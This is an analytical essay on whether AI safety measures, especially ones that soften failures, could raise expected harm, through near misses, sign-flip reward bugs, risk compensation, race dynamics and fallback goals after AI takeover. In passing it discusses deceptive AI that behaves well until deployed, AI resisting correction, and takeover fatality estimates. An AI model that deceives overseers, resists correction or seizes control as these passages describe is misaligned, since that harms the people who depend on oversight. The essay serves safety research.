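Some safety work does act like the climber's chalk, helping AI advance to a point where failures would be worse. Sterri and Skjelbred point out in *Automation and Its Discontents* that training on human ratings, developed partly for safety, arguably made AI reliable enough to sell. In *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, Schmied (2026) includes this kind of acceleration among the dangers he takes seriously, though he puts the chance that safety work has done more good than harm so far at about 60%. Tests that catch only open misbehaviour could also make failures worse, because they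 would miss the deceptive systems Dung and Mai describe, which behave well until people have deployed them and made them more capable. The chalk comparison doesn't fit a pause, however. In an online discussion of the paper by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, one reader objected that many safety advocates want above all to halt development, which is more like asking the climber to stay where she is.

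More powerful AI tends to do more damage, but there are exceptions. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, finds this link between power and damage in four chains of reasoning from three speakers on the pessimistic side. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats mistakes separately from misalignment, because an AI makes mistakes when it lacks ability or information, and a more capable one should make fewer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an initial failure becomes a catastrophe only if it spreads, the barriers against it fail and people lose any realistic chance of recovery. Greater power may make all three more likely, but poor preparation may do so too.

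There might also be a limit to how much damage an AI can do. If nothing were worse than extinction, an AI that could already kill everyone would do no more harm by failing later, and the delay would give people extra years of life. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne accept that their argument would no longer apply once AI reached such a limit, but they doubt that there is one, because AI could also torture people forever. Once AI can kill everyone, their argument therefore depends on the possibility of futures worse than extinction.

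### If failure is not certain

The argument depends mostly on the premise that failure is certain. Suppose a catastrophe of severity 100 is certain without some safety measure, and the measure raises the severity to 150.

| Chance of failure with the measure | Severity | Expected loss (100 without the measure) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 150 | 150 |
| 80% | 150 | 120 |
| 67% | 150 | 100 |
| 50% | 150 | 75 |

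A measure that makes failures 50% worse raises the expected loss only if the chance of failure stays above two thirds of its original level. If the measure halves the chance, the expected loss falls by a quarter, whatever the starting chance. For example, a 10% chance of losing 100 becomes a 5% chance of losing 150, which reduces the expected loss from 10 to 7.5. A measure that halves the chance would have to double the severity to cancel out the benefit.

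But halving the risk in each year may not halve the risk of ever failing. Suppose that each year there is a fixed chance h that AI fails and a fixed chance s that the danger ends for good, perhaps because researchers find a lasting solution. If a failure in year t does t units of harm, the expected loss is h/(h + s)².

| Yearly chance that the danger ends | Expected loss with a 10% yearly risk | Expected loss with a 5% yearly risk |
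|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 20 |
| 5% | 4.4 | 5 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 1.1 | 0.8 |

If the danger never ends, as in the climber's case, halving the yearly risk only delays the average failure from year 10 to year 20 and doubles the harm. Once the danger has more than about a 7% chance of ending each year, halving the risk reduces the expected harm. The climber argument would be stronger if damage grew faster and weaker if damage had a ceiling.

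In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss four ways the danger might end or never arrive. Science could stall, humanity could ban the research, powerful AIs could have goals that don't lead them to destroy people, or people could reliably detect and disable any whose goals do. They think each of these faces serious obstacles. *Defending Alignment* (Svarc, 2025) argues that they have not shown that powerful AIs would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. In their published reply, they say they don't think their points prove that alignment will fail. Two of the three also wrote the climber paper, and this position is hard to combine with a premise of certain failure.

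### Optimism and holism

The climber paper considers three replies, which it calls optimism, holism and mitigation. Optimists deny that failure is certain. The philosophers answer that having fewer disasters is not enough, because it only means a longer wait for a worse one. Safety would have to improve faster than danger grows, and they see three obstacles:

- **Bottlenecking.** Every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, such as regulators and off switches, which limits how reliable it can become.
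- **Perfection barrier.** Near-perfect safety takes fine control, while destruction doesn't. Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board.
- **Equilibrium fluctuation.** Even if AI helps with safety, the balance between safety and danger will vary, and one bad period may be enough. If Superman and Lex Luthor both keep getting stronger, the later Luthor first gets ahead, the worse the disaster.

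How much these obstacles matter depends on the timescale. A risk that stays at 0.1% a year leaves a 90% chance of getting through a century, but only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 years. *AI Survival Stories* considers a period of a few thousand years. If the risk instead started at 1% and halved every year, the total risk over all time would stay below 2%. Failure is therefore certain only if there is some minimum risk that no invention or institution ever removes. *AI Survival Stories* gives reasons to expect such a minimum but doesn't estimate its size.

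Holists accept that safety measures make the first failure worse, but they also consider everything that follows. In the paper's example, a terrorist will attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If only the village can be saved, people should save it, even though the first successful attack will then be much larger. The philosophers agree, but they think the AI case is less simple, because losing the village might have led the town to protect itself. They also reject the view that AI's benefits will outweigh even a final catastrophe. An AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus, and they think nobody can predict whether the good or bad effects will be greater.

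Another form of holism holds that people learn from failures, and learn more from severe ones. The philosophers answer that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse. This assumes that later climbs don't depend on earlier ones, which someone who expects people to learn would deny. But people can also learn without a disaster. According to *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), safety-critical industries stay safe by preserving ways to report, contest and recover from errors, and these can work on small errors as well as large ones.

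### Small accidents as warnings

*AI Survival Stories* gives a related argument that does not assume failure is certain. In its example, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody restricts further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, governments might have banned AI research.

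Suppose the city has 100,000 people. Saving it would cause more expected deaths than it prevented if it raised the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 80,000, counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today. This kind of reasoning could excuse almost any neglect, because nobody could measure a change that small or even be sure of its direction. A disaster might lead governments to race for stronger AI instead of banning it.

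Cappelen and colleagues propose "accident leveraging", working to turn an accident or near-accident into a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that the accident would have to be alarming but not irreparable, that companies could present it as a glitch they can fix, and that a deceptive AI might give no warning. Vredenburgh adds that some risks build up unseen, as when banks run down their reserves for years before a crisis. She also objects that a regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of a useful accident would be using the accident's victims as a mere means.

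Cappelen and colleagues reply that their proposal supports neither causing accidents nor allowing them. But in their original paper, they suggest that people who favour leveraging may have reason to prefer making companies pay after an accident over licensing their products beforehand. They admit that making companies pay afterwards is less likely to prevent accidents. A government could avoid the problem by licensing products and preparing a response to the accidents that happen anyway.

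### Is softening harder than prevention?

The climber paper calls softening "mitigation". In its example, this means accepting that the climber will fall and putting a net under her. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne accept ordinary relief, such as developing an antiviral for a patient whom an AI is about to infect. But they doubt that softening can do much about a final catastrophe, because undoing damage takes more precision than causing it, and death can't be undone at all. Anyone can make a ripple in a pond by throwing a rock, but cancelling the ripple takes very precise movements and gets harder as it spreads. Softening also depends on the same fallible people and devices as prevention.

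The ripple is a good comparison for disaster relief but a poor one for surrogate goals or training against malice. Developers put those measures in place before the failure to change what the AI does, not to repair what it has done. Softening also doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Anyone who believes failure is certain has a strong reason to work on softening, because p would then be 1 and the expected loss would equal the severity, so reducing severity would be the only way left to reduce the loss.

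The philosophers also worry that softening could change when failures happen. A later failure would involve a more powerful AI. A wider spread of dates around the same average would also raise the expected damage if damage grows at an increasing rate. For example, if damage grows with the square of time and a failure in year 10 does 100 units of harm, a failure that is equally likely in year 5 or year 15 does 125 on average. The arithmetic is right, but the paper doesn't explain why softening would spread out the dates.

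The philosophers concede that climbing with handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea. The handles would make a fall less likely, and the climber could also grab them on the way down. Suppose she would otherwise fall from 10 metres and suffer 10 units of harm. If the handles let her reach 15 metres but halve the harm per metre, she suffers 7.5 units. Training that makes an AI less malicious might work this way, provided that its effects survive the failure.

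### Almost the right goals

Near misses, one of Gloor's three kinds of bad outcome, could make failures worse even if AI never became more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues argue that an AI competing with people for resources would be more likely to wipe them out than to keep them in lasting misery, since the competition that pushed people down to subsistence would then push them below it. A near miss is an exception because the AI's goals include the existence of minds.

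In Tomasik's version on his website Reducing Suffering, an AI asked to fill the universe with happy creatures builds abnormal brains that suffer from severe mental illness. In a more extreme case, the AI has a perfect description of human values but a sign error makes it minimise them, and the result is worse the more accurate the description is.

Small errors of this kind also happen between people. In 2016, an aide to John Podesta, chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff about a suspicious email. A staff member replied that it was "legitimate", and the attackers got into Podesta's account. He later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Tomasik points out that a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

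He compares the risk of near misses to the Laffer curve in economics, on which tax revenue is zero at tax rates of 0% and 100% and highest somewhere in between. He assumes that with no alignment research, AIs would have goals unrelated to people and there would be almost no near misses. With perfect research, there would be none. Between these extremes, more research first raises the risk and then lowers it.

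A simple model with invented numbers shows how this affects the expected loss. Suppose an AI must first come to care about minds and then get their welfare right, and that each step succeeds with probability r. An AI that fails at the first step is indifferent and does 100 units of harm, while one that fails at the second is a near miss and does 500.

| r | Indifferent AI | Near miss | Any failure | Average severity of a failure | Expected loss |
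|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 16% | 96% | 167 | 160 |
| 40% | 60% | 24% | 84% | 214 | 180 |
| 60% | 40% | 24% | 64% | 250 | 160 |
| 80% | 20% | 16% | 36% | 278 | 100 |

As r rises, failures become rarer but the average failure gets worse. The expected loss rises at first, peaks at r = 40% and then falls. If near misses were even worse, the peak would come at a higher r, though in this model never above 50%. If near misses were no worse than indifferent AIs, the expected loss would fall steadily as r rose.

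Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that alignment research moves AI from indifference to near misses. He argues that every developer wants an AI to do what they ask, with or without a safety community, and he expects the obvious techniques to produce goals at least vaguely related to that. He compares this to a dartboard on which the bullseye is very good, some other areas are terrible, and missing the board scores zero. If nearly every throw will hit the board anyway, better aim is an improvement. In the model, this means the first step succeeds 90% of the time whatever researchers do. Raising the success rate of the second step from 20% to 40% then cuts near misses from 72% to 54% and the expected loss from 370 to 280.

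Language models partly support Byrnes's claim, since developers have commercial reasons to train them on human writing and human ratings. But an AI can know what people value without caring about it. Byrnes also limits the claim to the kind of AI he considers most likely, and accepts that other kinds might end up with random goals. Bringing an AI's goals closer to human values might not help in every case, because an AI that cared more about minds might create more of them, or get into conflicts in which others threatened those minds.

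Tomasik isn't sure that near misses are worse than the alternatives. His misguided AI might at least avoid the worst agonies, while a paperclip maximiser would simulate them if that were useful. He prefers more research on avoiding near misses to either increasing or reducing alignment research in general.

Tomasik worries most about errors that reverse an AI's goal. In one rough calculation, an ordinary future contains a millionth of the suffering that an AI could create if it tried. Teaching an AI to oppose suffering could then prevent at most that millionth, while a reversal would produce the full amount. The teaching would do harm on average if the chance of a reversal were more than about one in a million. The estimates for related errors in the online discussion of such bugs are 1 in 30,000, which is above that threshold, and less than one in a million, which is below it. Tomasik calls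 the calculation simplistic and draws no firm conclusion from it.

### The reversed reward of 2019

The OpenAI accident with a reversed reward happened while Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues were using human ratings to train GPT-2 for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). The model had 774 million parameters, which is small by today's standards. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), someone introduced the bug while reorganising the code. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished. OpenAI suggested copying Toyota's Andon cord, so that any of the human raters could stop the training.

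The accident fits Tomasik's pattern. A cruder error that reversed only the reward would usually have produced incoherent text, but this one turned the raters' precise description of what to avoid into the model's target. The bug was easy to fix because GPT-2 could not resist correction. We can learn little from this case about how often such a bug would get past the checks on a far more powerful system.

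### Keeping away from the worst designs

*Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2017) proposes keeping precise descriptions of the worst outcomes out of an AI's goals. A hyperexistential risk is the risk that an AI produces an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. If V is a complete measure of human values, flipping a single sign would turn an AI that maximises V into one that maximises −V. Anyone who wanted to extort something from the AI could also use V to work out the most effective threat.

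In the article on the website Arbital, Yudkowsky first considers adding a decoy. The AI would maximise U = V + W, where W ranks a piece of paper bearing a certain meaningless string as the worst thing possible. If the sign flipped, the AI would fill the universe with these pieces of paper. An extortionist would also threaten to make them, much as with a surrogate goal. But the AI would realise that the only reason to make such papers is that W penalises them, so it would want to leave W out of any successor it built.

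A better decoy would be a harmless event that would sometimes happen anyway, because deleting W would not prevent it. Its weight is hard to set, because the AI should spend little effort on preventing the event in normal operation, but after a reversal the event must attract the AI more than all the terrible things in −V. The weight can meet both requirements only if the event is easy to prevent.

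Yudkowsky prefers that early AIs be built for limited tasks and never given a full description of human values. Such an AI would avoid any side effects its operators had not approved. Its trainers would label both death and fates worse than death simply as "bad". If an error reversed the sign of its goals, the AI could still be deadly, but nothing in those goals would direct it towards torture. He does not think designers can stay equally far from building an AI that causes extinction, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is a small change away from one that destroys it. He considers it more realistic to stay far from designs that lead to the worst futures, because those futures are a much narrower set of outcomes.

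The proposal has drawbacks. One reader pointed out that an AI that treats death and something worse as equally bad would not choose the lesser evil if forced to choose between them, and would not help a gravely ill person who begged to die. Another doubted that an AI could learn what people value without learning just as much about what they hate.

That doubt is stronger for language models, since developers can't easily keep what people dread out of the training text, though they can try to keep it from shaping the model's goals. Even so, a small change may be enough to make a model malicious. Training GPT-4o on a few thousand examples of flawed code made it malicious in unrelated conversations, even though nobody had reversed a sign.

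## Can softening failure make failure more likely?

Softening makes an AI failure less harmful, and people who expect less harm from a failure may do less to prevent it. This effect has two names, depending on who bears the harm. Risk compensation means taking more risk because a protective measure has made the risk less harmful or made it seem so. In Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the economist David Henderson recalls driving at 65 to 70 miles an hour when his young daughter asked to undo her seat belt to reach for a book. He slowed to 55 while she did it, so he had been driving faster because she was wearing her belt.

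Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone or something else will bear part of the loss. For example, property owners with fire insurance may take fewer precautions because the insurer would pay for most of the damage (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024, *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*).

AI developers already face moral hazard, since most of the people an AI failure would hurt don't work for them. Softening failure could add risk compensation, with developers taking more risks because they expect failure to do less harm.

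### How much extra risk cancels the benefit?

Suppose a softening measure cuts severity by a share s, and people respond by taking more risk, so that the probability of failure rises by a share r. The expected loss changes from p × D to

p(1 + r) × D(1 − s)

The two are equal when (1 + r)(1 − s) = 1, which gives

r = s / (1 − s)

A 20% cut in the severity of failure reduces expected harm unless the probability of failure rises by 25% or more, for example from 10% to 12.5%.

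The probability of failure also can't exceed 100%. If it is already 60%, it can rise by at most two thirds, but it would have to double to cancel a 50% cut in severity. Even if failure became certain, the expected loss would fall from 0.6D to 0.5D. In general, if the starting probability is above 1 − s, no amount of recklessness can cancel the cut.

| Cut in severity | Rise in probability that cancels it | Starting probability above which nothing can cancel it |
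|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 90% |
| 20% | 25% | 80% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 80% | 400% | 20% |
| 90% | 900% | 10% |

People who think AI failure is likely have less reason to worry that softening it will make it more likely, because its probability can't rise above 100%. If someone puts the chance at 10%, failure could become up to ten times as likely, so a softening measure is certain to reduce expected harm only if it removes more than 90% of the harm from a failure.

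The rule uses the actual cut in severity, but people respond to the cut they expect. If developers think a measure halves the harm, and so let the probability of failure double, but the measure actually cuts the harm by only 10%, the expected loss rises by 80%. The danger is therefore greatest when a measure works poorly but has a good reputation.

Economic theory mostly predicts some compensation, but not how much. *When is safety a normal good?* (Peter 2022) finds that people facing a smaller loss usually spend less on preventing it. The exception is a very risk-averse person who could lose a large share of their wealth, for whom a smaller loss can make prevention easier to afford. That exception is hard to apply to extinction, because no one would survive to use the remaining money.

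### Seat belts, airbags and racing cars

The best-known evidence comes from a 1975 study of American car safety by the economist Sam Peltzman. In the second half of the 1960s, the federal government required seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Peltzman estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules and compared it with the actual rate. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result he was most confident about, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". Deaths inside cars fell, but deaths among pedestrians and motorcyclists, whom the new equipment didn't protect, rose enough to offset the fall completely.

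Later researchers mostly found less compensation. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found that drivers took somewhat more risk, but that the engineering benefits were far larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found little or no compensation. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman calls his original study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate to redo it. He stands by the theory, and says the continuing debate is about how large the response is in particular cases.

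Seat belt laws provide a cleaner test, because American states adopted them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that belt use reduced deaths, though by less than the federal road safety agency had assumed, and found no significant evidence that drivers compensated by driving less carefully. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended the data to cover 1983 to 2019. It found that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside cars by 5 to 9%. The benefit grew from about 5% in the first year to more than 8% after four years, whereas it should have shrunk if drivers had gradually grown careless. Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists did not clearly rise, but when populous states were given more weight, most estimates linked the switch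 from a weaker to a stronger law with more deaths outside the car.

The evidence on airbags and antilock brakes is less clear. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, when both were still optional in many cars. They found that neither had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. But they estimated that airbags cut the chance of an evident injury by 20%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points. That is compatible with drivers fully offsetting the benefit, and also with no offsetting at all, since engineers had predicted a cut of at most 40%.

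Their more useful finding for AI may be that safety-conscious drivers were the most likely to buy the equipment, though they had the least to gain from it. Careful AI developers are similarly the most likely to install softening measures. If a developer with a 2% chance of failure halves the severity but then takes less care, so that the chance rises to 4%, the expected harm is unchanged.

Compensation looks strongest in motor racing. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* studied Formula One from 1963 to 1973 and estimated that safety changes left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Drivers responded more strongly to changes in how likely a crash was to kill them than to safety changes in general. In NASCAR, according to a 2010 study quoted by Econlib, compulsory head and neck restraints almost eliminated serious injuries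 to drivers while accidents per race went up, so drivers compensated only partly and were much better off overall.

AI companies are more like racing drivers than commuters. A safer car lets racing drivers try harder to beat their rivals, while commuters gain a few minutes at most by driving faster.

### The prospect of cooling the planet

Solar geoengineering means reflecting some sunlight back into space to cool the Earth. It would soften the effects of greenhouse gases without removing the gases, so critics fear that even talking about it will weaken support for cutting emissions. People usually call this moral hazard, but *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2022) notes that many experts consider the term a misnomer. One alternative is "risk compensation".

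Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo tested whether reading about solar geoengineering weakens support for cutting emissions. They recruited 2,284 Americans without telling them that the study was about climate. One group read about solar geoengineering, another about ordinary ways to cut emissions, and a third about racism. The participants could then donate money they had earned in the study to climate charities and click on links to climate petitions. They also stated their support for a carbon tax and their own plans to reduce emissions. Reading about geoengineering had no significant effect, and further tests counted against a large one. However, the sums were under 50 pence, and a single text can't reproduce the effect of years of public debate. One earlier experiment had found less support for cutting emissions, and two had found more.

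Cherry and colleagues used a game with larger payments, about $21 per person. In each of 15 rounds, 120 students in groups of three decided how much of 100 units to invest in preventing a shared loss. From the sixth round, some of them knew they would get a second chance to limit the damage with a free but imperfect technology. These students invested 41 units on average, compared with 32.6 for those without the technology. The prospect of softening the loss probably increased prevention because any one player could impose too much of the technology on the whole group, and the others feared this enough to invest in making it less necessary.

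In another game, reported in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*, one player acted as the policymaker for a group trying to avert a simulated climate disaster. According to Kline's (2022) summary, *New paper on moral hazard and geo-engineering*, having geoengineering available did not reduce the group's other efforts, but policymakers were reluctant to use it because they expected those efforts to fall. Their fear of compensation did harm even though the compensation did not occur. Funders who reject softening AI failure only because they fear it will weaken prevention could make the same mistake.

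These experiments all tested members of the public or students, who have little money at stake in fossil fuels. Economic models are less reassuring. In the model in *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), geoengineering lowers temperatures and therefore the optimal carbon tax, which raises emissions and the value of fossil fuels. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* argues that vested interests will surely use the technology as another excuse to do too little. AI failure depends mostly on companies, and evidence about ordinary people is a poor guide to how companies that profit from a risk will behave.

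### When developers race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the standard model of a race to build AI. Each of several teams chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to each rival, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

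When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the equilibrium is

safety level = μ / (e × n)

with a maximum of 1. Here n is the number of teams and μ is the range over which their capabilities vary. More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous, while a large μ makes it safer, because cutting corners then does less to change who wins. Telling the teams about capabilities raises the danger further.

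All disasters are equally bad in this model, so it has no place for softening, but adding one is easy. Let D be the severity of a disaster to the teams, as a share of its original severity. Suppose a team trims its safety level by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth e times the safety level. If it wins, which happens one time in n, the chance of disaster is higher by ε, at a cost of D. At the equilibrium these balance:

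safety level × e / μ = D / n

so the safety level is now μD/(en), and halving the severity halves the safety level. The table uses μ = 1 and e = 0.25, and counts the original disaster as 100 units of harm.

| Severity | Five teams: chance of disaster | Five teams: expected loss | Ten teams: chance of disaster | Ten teams: expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 20 | 60% | 60 |
| 75 | 40% | 30 | 70% | 52.5 |
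| 50 | 60% | 30 | 80% | 40 |
| 25 | 80% | 20 | 90% | 22.5 |

With five teams, halving the severity of a disaster triples its probability, which raises the expected loss by half. Softening has to remove more than three quarters of the harm before it lowers the expected loss. With ten teams, the race is already so dangerous that softening can't make disaster much more likely, so even a little softening helps.

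This is a harsh model, in which the teams answer to no regulators or customers and know exactly how severe a disaster would be. But other race models contain a similar effect. Robert Trager and colleagues have modeled races between countries that trade off safety against performance, and found that better safety knowledge need not reduce the total risk, because competitors can use it to go faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms advancing under a shared risk of disaster, who race forever if the risk is low and don't race if it is high. That model is about how likely a disaster is, but firms that weigh expected losses could respond to a milder disaster in much the same way as to a less likely one.

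Real people may be less calculating. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether participants' choices between safe and unsafe development depended mainly on the level of risk, their own appetite for risk or the state of the race. As the title indicates, falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option. To the extent that developers take risks because they are losing rather than because they have weighed the harm, reducing the harm should change their behaviour less than the table suggests.

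### Insurance and liability

Governments could counter moral hazard by making AI developers pay for the damage they cause. Whether insurance would then help or hurt depends on how insurers set their prices. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 100 and could halve that chance with a precaution that costs 3.

- **No insurance.** The precaution saves 5 in expected damages, so the developer buys it.
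- **Insurance at a fixed price.** The insurer pays for any damage and the premium stays the same, so the developer saves nothing and skips the precaution.
- **Insurance priced by risk.** The premium falls from 10 to 5, so the developer buys the precaution.
- **Insurance priced by risk, with the government paying half.** The developer's share of the premium falls from 5 to 2.5, which is less than the precaution costs, so the developer skips it.

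The argument for compulsory insurance relies on the third case. Insurers would act as a kind of private regulator by inspecting AI companies and charging the careless ones more. The argument against it is that insurers can't price a catastrophe that has never happened, so they may charge every company about the same.

Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2002), in *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism*, cite evidence of moral hazard in insurance for car theft, workplace injuries and health. They also analyse government support for terrorism insurance, which the US government committed more than $250 billion over three years to back after the September 2001 attacks. They argue that such subsidies are partly meant to discourage people from protecting themselves in ways such as abandoning city centres. A similar guarantee for AI companies would also discourage precautions, but ones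 that everyone else wants the companies to take.

Liability also stops working once the damage exceeds what a company can pay, or if an extinction leaves nobody alive to sue. A company worth $500 billion that did $5 trillion of damage would go bankrupt even if softening halved the damage. The softening therefore gives it no financial reason to take more risk, but it also has no financial reason to pay for the softening. If it could pay for the damage, it would have both reasons.

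### Demanding more because conflict costs less

Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which make failed bargaining less destructive, could also make it more common. Suppose two AIs clash in 10% of their negotiations and each clash does 80 units of damage, for an expected loss of 8. An SPI cuts the damage to 40, which lowers the expected loss to 4 if the AIs clash as often as before. But if they know that clashes are less destructive, they may demand more. If they then clash 25% of the time, the expected loss rises to 10, more than the original 8.

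This is consistent with the promise that an SPI leaves everyone better off whatever their original strategies, because with the new demands and no SPI, the loss would have been 20. The promise holds for any given set of demands, but the agents can still choose different demands because they expect to have an SPI.

Before joining, an agent therefore needs to know that the other side won't demand more as a result. DiGiovanni proposes two ways to make that precise:

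- **Participation independence.** An agent makes the same demands as it would have made if the other side had not taken part in the SPI.
- **Foreknowledge independence.** An agent makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known, before setting them, that the other side would not take part.

An agent can meet the first condition and break the second. Suppose it expects the other side to take part, so it demands 60% of some resource, and it sticks to 60% even if the other side stays out. It has participation independence, because its demand doesn't depend on what the other side does. But if it had known that the other side would stay out, it would have demanded only 50%. It demanded more because it expected any conflict to be softened. If the other side does stay out and demands 50%, the demands add up to 110%, and the conflict that follows is not softened.

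Participation independence is enough to protect the other side, whose bargaining position is no worse than if that side had refused. The argument for foreknowledge independence is less settled, though some researchers consider it important. An AI that meets this condition won't have provoked extra conflicts with AIs that never adopt SPIs. DiGiovanni regards both definitions as provisional.

Under the stricter condition, an owner should give an AI a surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal that draws threats away from what the owner values, before the AI's demands are set. If the owner sets the demands first, they can be greedy, since the threats will fall on something the owner doesn't care about. An AI that already has the surrogate goal does care about those threats, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. Even this order may not be enough, because the owner could make bolder decisions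 in the preceding years, including about how to train AI systems, knowing that a surrogate goal will be available later.

### Would AI developers do this?

Nobody appears to have measured whether AI developers take more risk when they expect failures to be less severe. The effect would be hard to detect in their records, because there are few leading developers and they change many things at once. Most softening measures also exist only on paper, and a measure that developers haven't heard of can't lead them to take more risk. Researchers could run an experiment like the geoengineering ones, telling half of a company's staff about a softening measure and then asking everyone how much testing the next model needs.

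Some measures that soften failure may have little effect on how much risk developers accept, because an AI failure that kills everyone kills the developers too. Suppose the head of a company counts their own death as a loss of 100 and values a faster release at 5. They would then accept up to 5 percentage points of extra risk to release faster. A measure that reduces the suffering of minds created after humanity is gone doesn't change this calculation, because the head of the company dies either way. A shelter that would save them in half of all failures lowers the expected loss from a failure to 50, which raises the acceptable extra risk to 10 points.

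Measures that protect the people taking the risk are the most likely to encourage recklessness. In the race model with five teams, halving the harm to others while leaving the teams' own loss at 100 would keep the chance of disaster at 20% and cut the expected harm to others from 20 to 10. But a developer who holds back mainly out of concern about extreme suffering might hold back less once that danger looked smaller.

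Sharing the loss doesn't make developers careful, though. The calculation above leaves out the loss to the other 8 billion people, and the teams in the race model cut corners even though a disaster is as bad for them as for anyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. The prospect of shared extinction limits the additional risks that developers might take because of softening, but not the risks they already take.

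Companies could also use softening to argue for lighter regulation, whether or not it affects their sense of danger. A regulator could guard against this by deciding how low the probability of failure must be as if no softening measures existed, and then requiring those measures as well. This rule would resemble foreknowledge independence.

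## Should a failing AI leave an empty world rather than a terrible one?

If an AI's main goal has failed and good outcomes are out of reach, should its fallback goal favour a future without minds over one full of suffering? The question applies only when these are the only two options left, and much of the difficulty is knowing when that is true.

Ordinary shutdown, by contrast, leaves people alive and able to try again. A fallback that still works after the main goal has failed could make the AI stop. Any survivors would then get another chance, and if the AI had already killed everyone, stopping would leave a world with no people anyway. An instruction to empty the world adds something only if the suffering would continue after the AI stopped. For example, the AI might have built simulations that run without it, or a crueller AI might be ready to take its place. Even then, an AI that could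 end the simulations might also be able to make them bearable.

### How four ethical views rank the outcomes

The table compares three futures, assuming for simplicity that everyone alive today has died in all of them and that the AI civilisation contains some suffering but more happiness.

| View | No minds | Lasting mass suffering | AI civilisation with some value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | Second | Last | First |
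| Suffering-focused views | First or second | Last | First or second |
| Only existing people count | Tied | Tied | Tied |
| Rights-based views | Tied for first | Last | Tied for first |

A classical utilitarian assigns zero value to the empty world, positive value to the AI civilisation and a large negative value to the world of mass suffering.

Suffering-focused views also put mass suffering last, but they disagree about how to rank the other two outcomes. If the AI civilisation contains 10 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, it is better than the empty world only on views that count suffering less than 10 times as heavily as happiness. Some people give suffering a much larger weight. In the post *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, the author would accept one second of extreme suffering only in return for about ten years of extreme bliss, a ratio of 1 to 300 million, but calls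 the figure highly unstable.

If only people alive today count, nothing that happens after their deaths makes an outcome better or worse, so all three futures rank equally. Few people would be comfortable with such indifference to mass suffering. A version of the view that counts everyone who exists when the fallback triggers would avoid this indifference, at least if the miserable minds exist by then.

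On rights-based views, mass suffering violates the rights of those who suffer. Nobody has a right to be created, so the absence of an AI civilisation wrongs no one. But these views judge actions as well as outcomes, so an AI that killed minds against their will in order to spare them suffering could violate their rights too.

So three of the four views put mass suffering last, and the fourth is indifferent. That agreement depends on everyone already being dead, which may often not be the case. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of all people on average and cause extinction about 25% of the time. Sparing people would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of its eventual resources, so even a very weak motive to spare them could be enough. The paper puts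 the chance that such a motive exists and suffices at around 70%. One reader put the chance of an AI caring even a little at no more than 10 to 15%.

On the author's figures, a fallback that left the world empty after every takeover would kill about 4 billion people who would otherwise have survived. Someone who cares only about people already alive would have to reject it, unless those survivors would have faced something worse than death. The notes describe this possibility as unlikely.

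### When would an unaligned AI be morally valuable?

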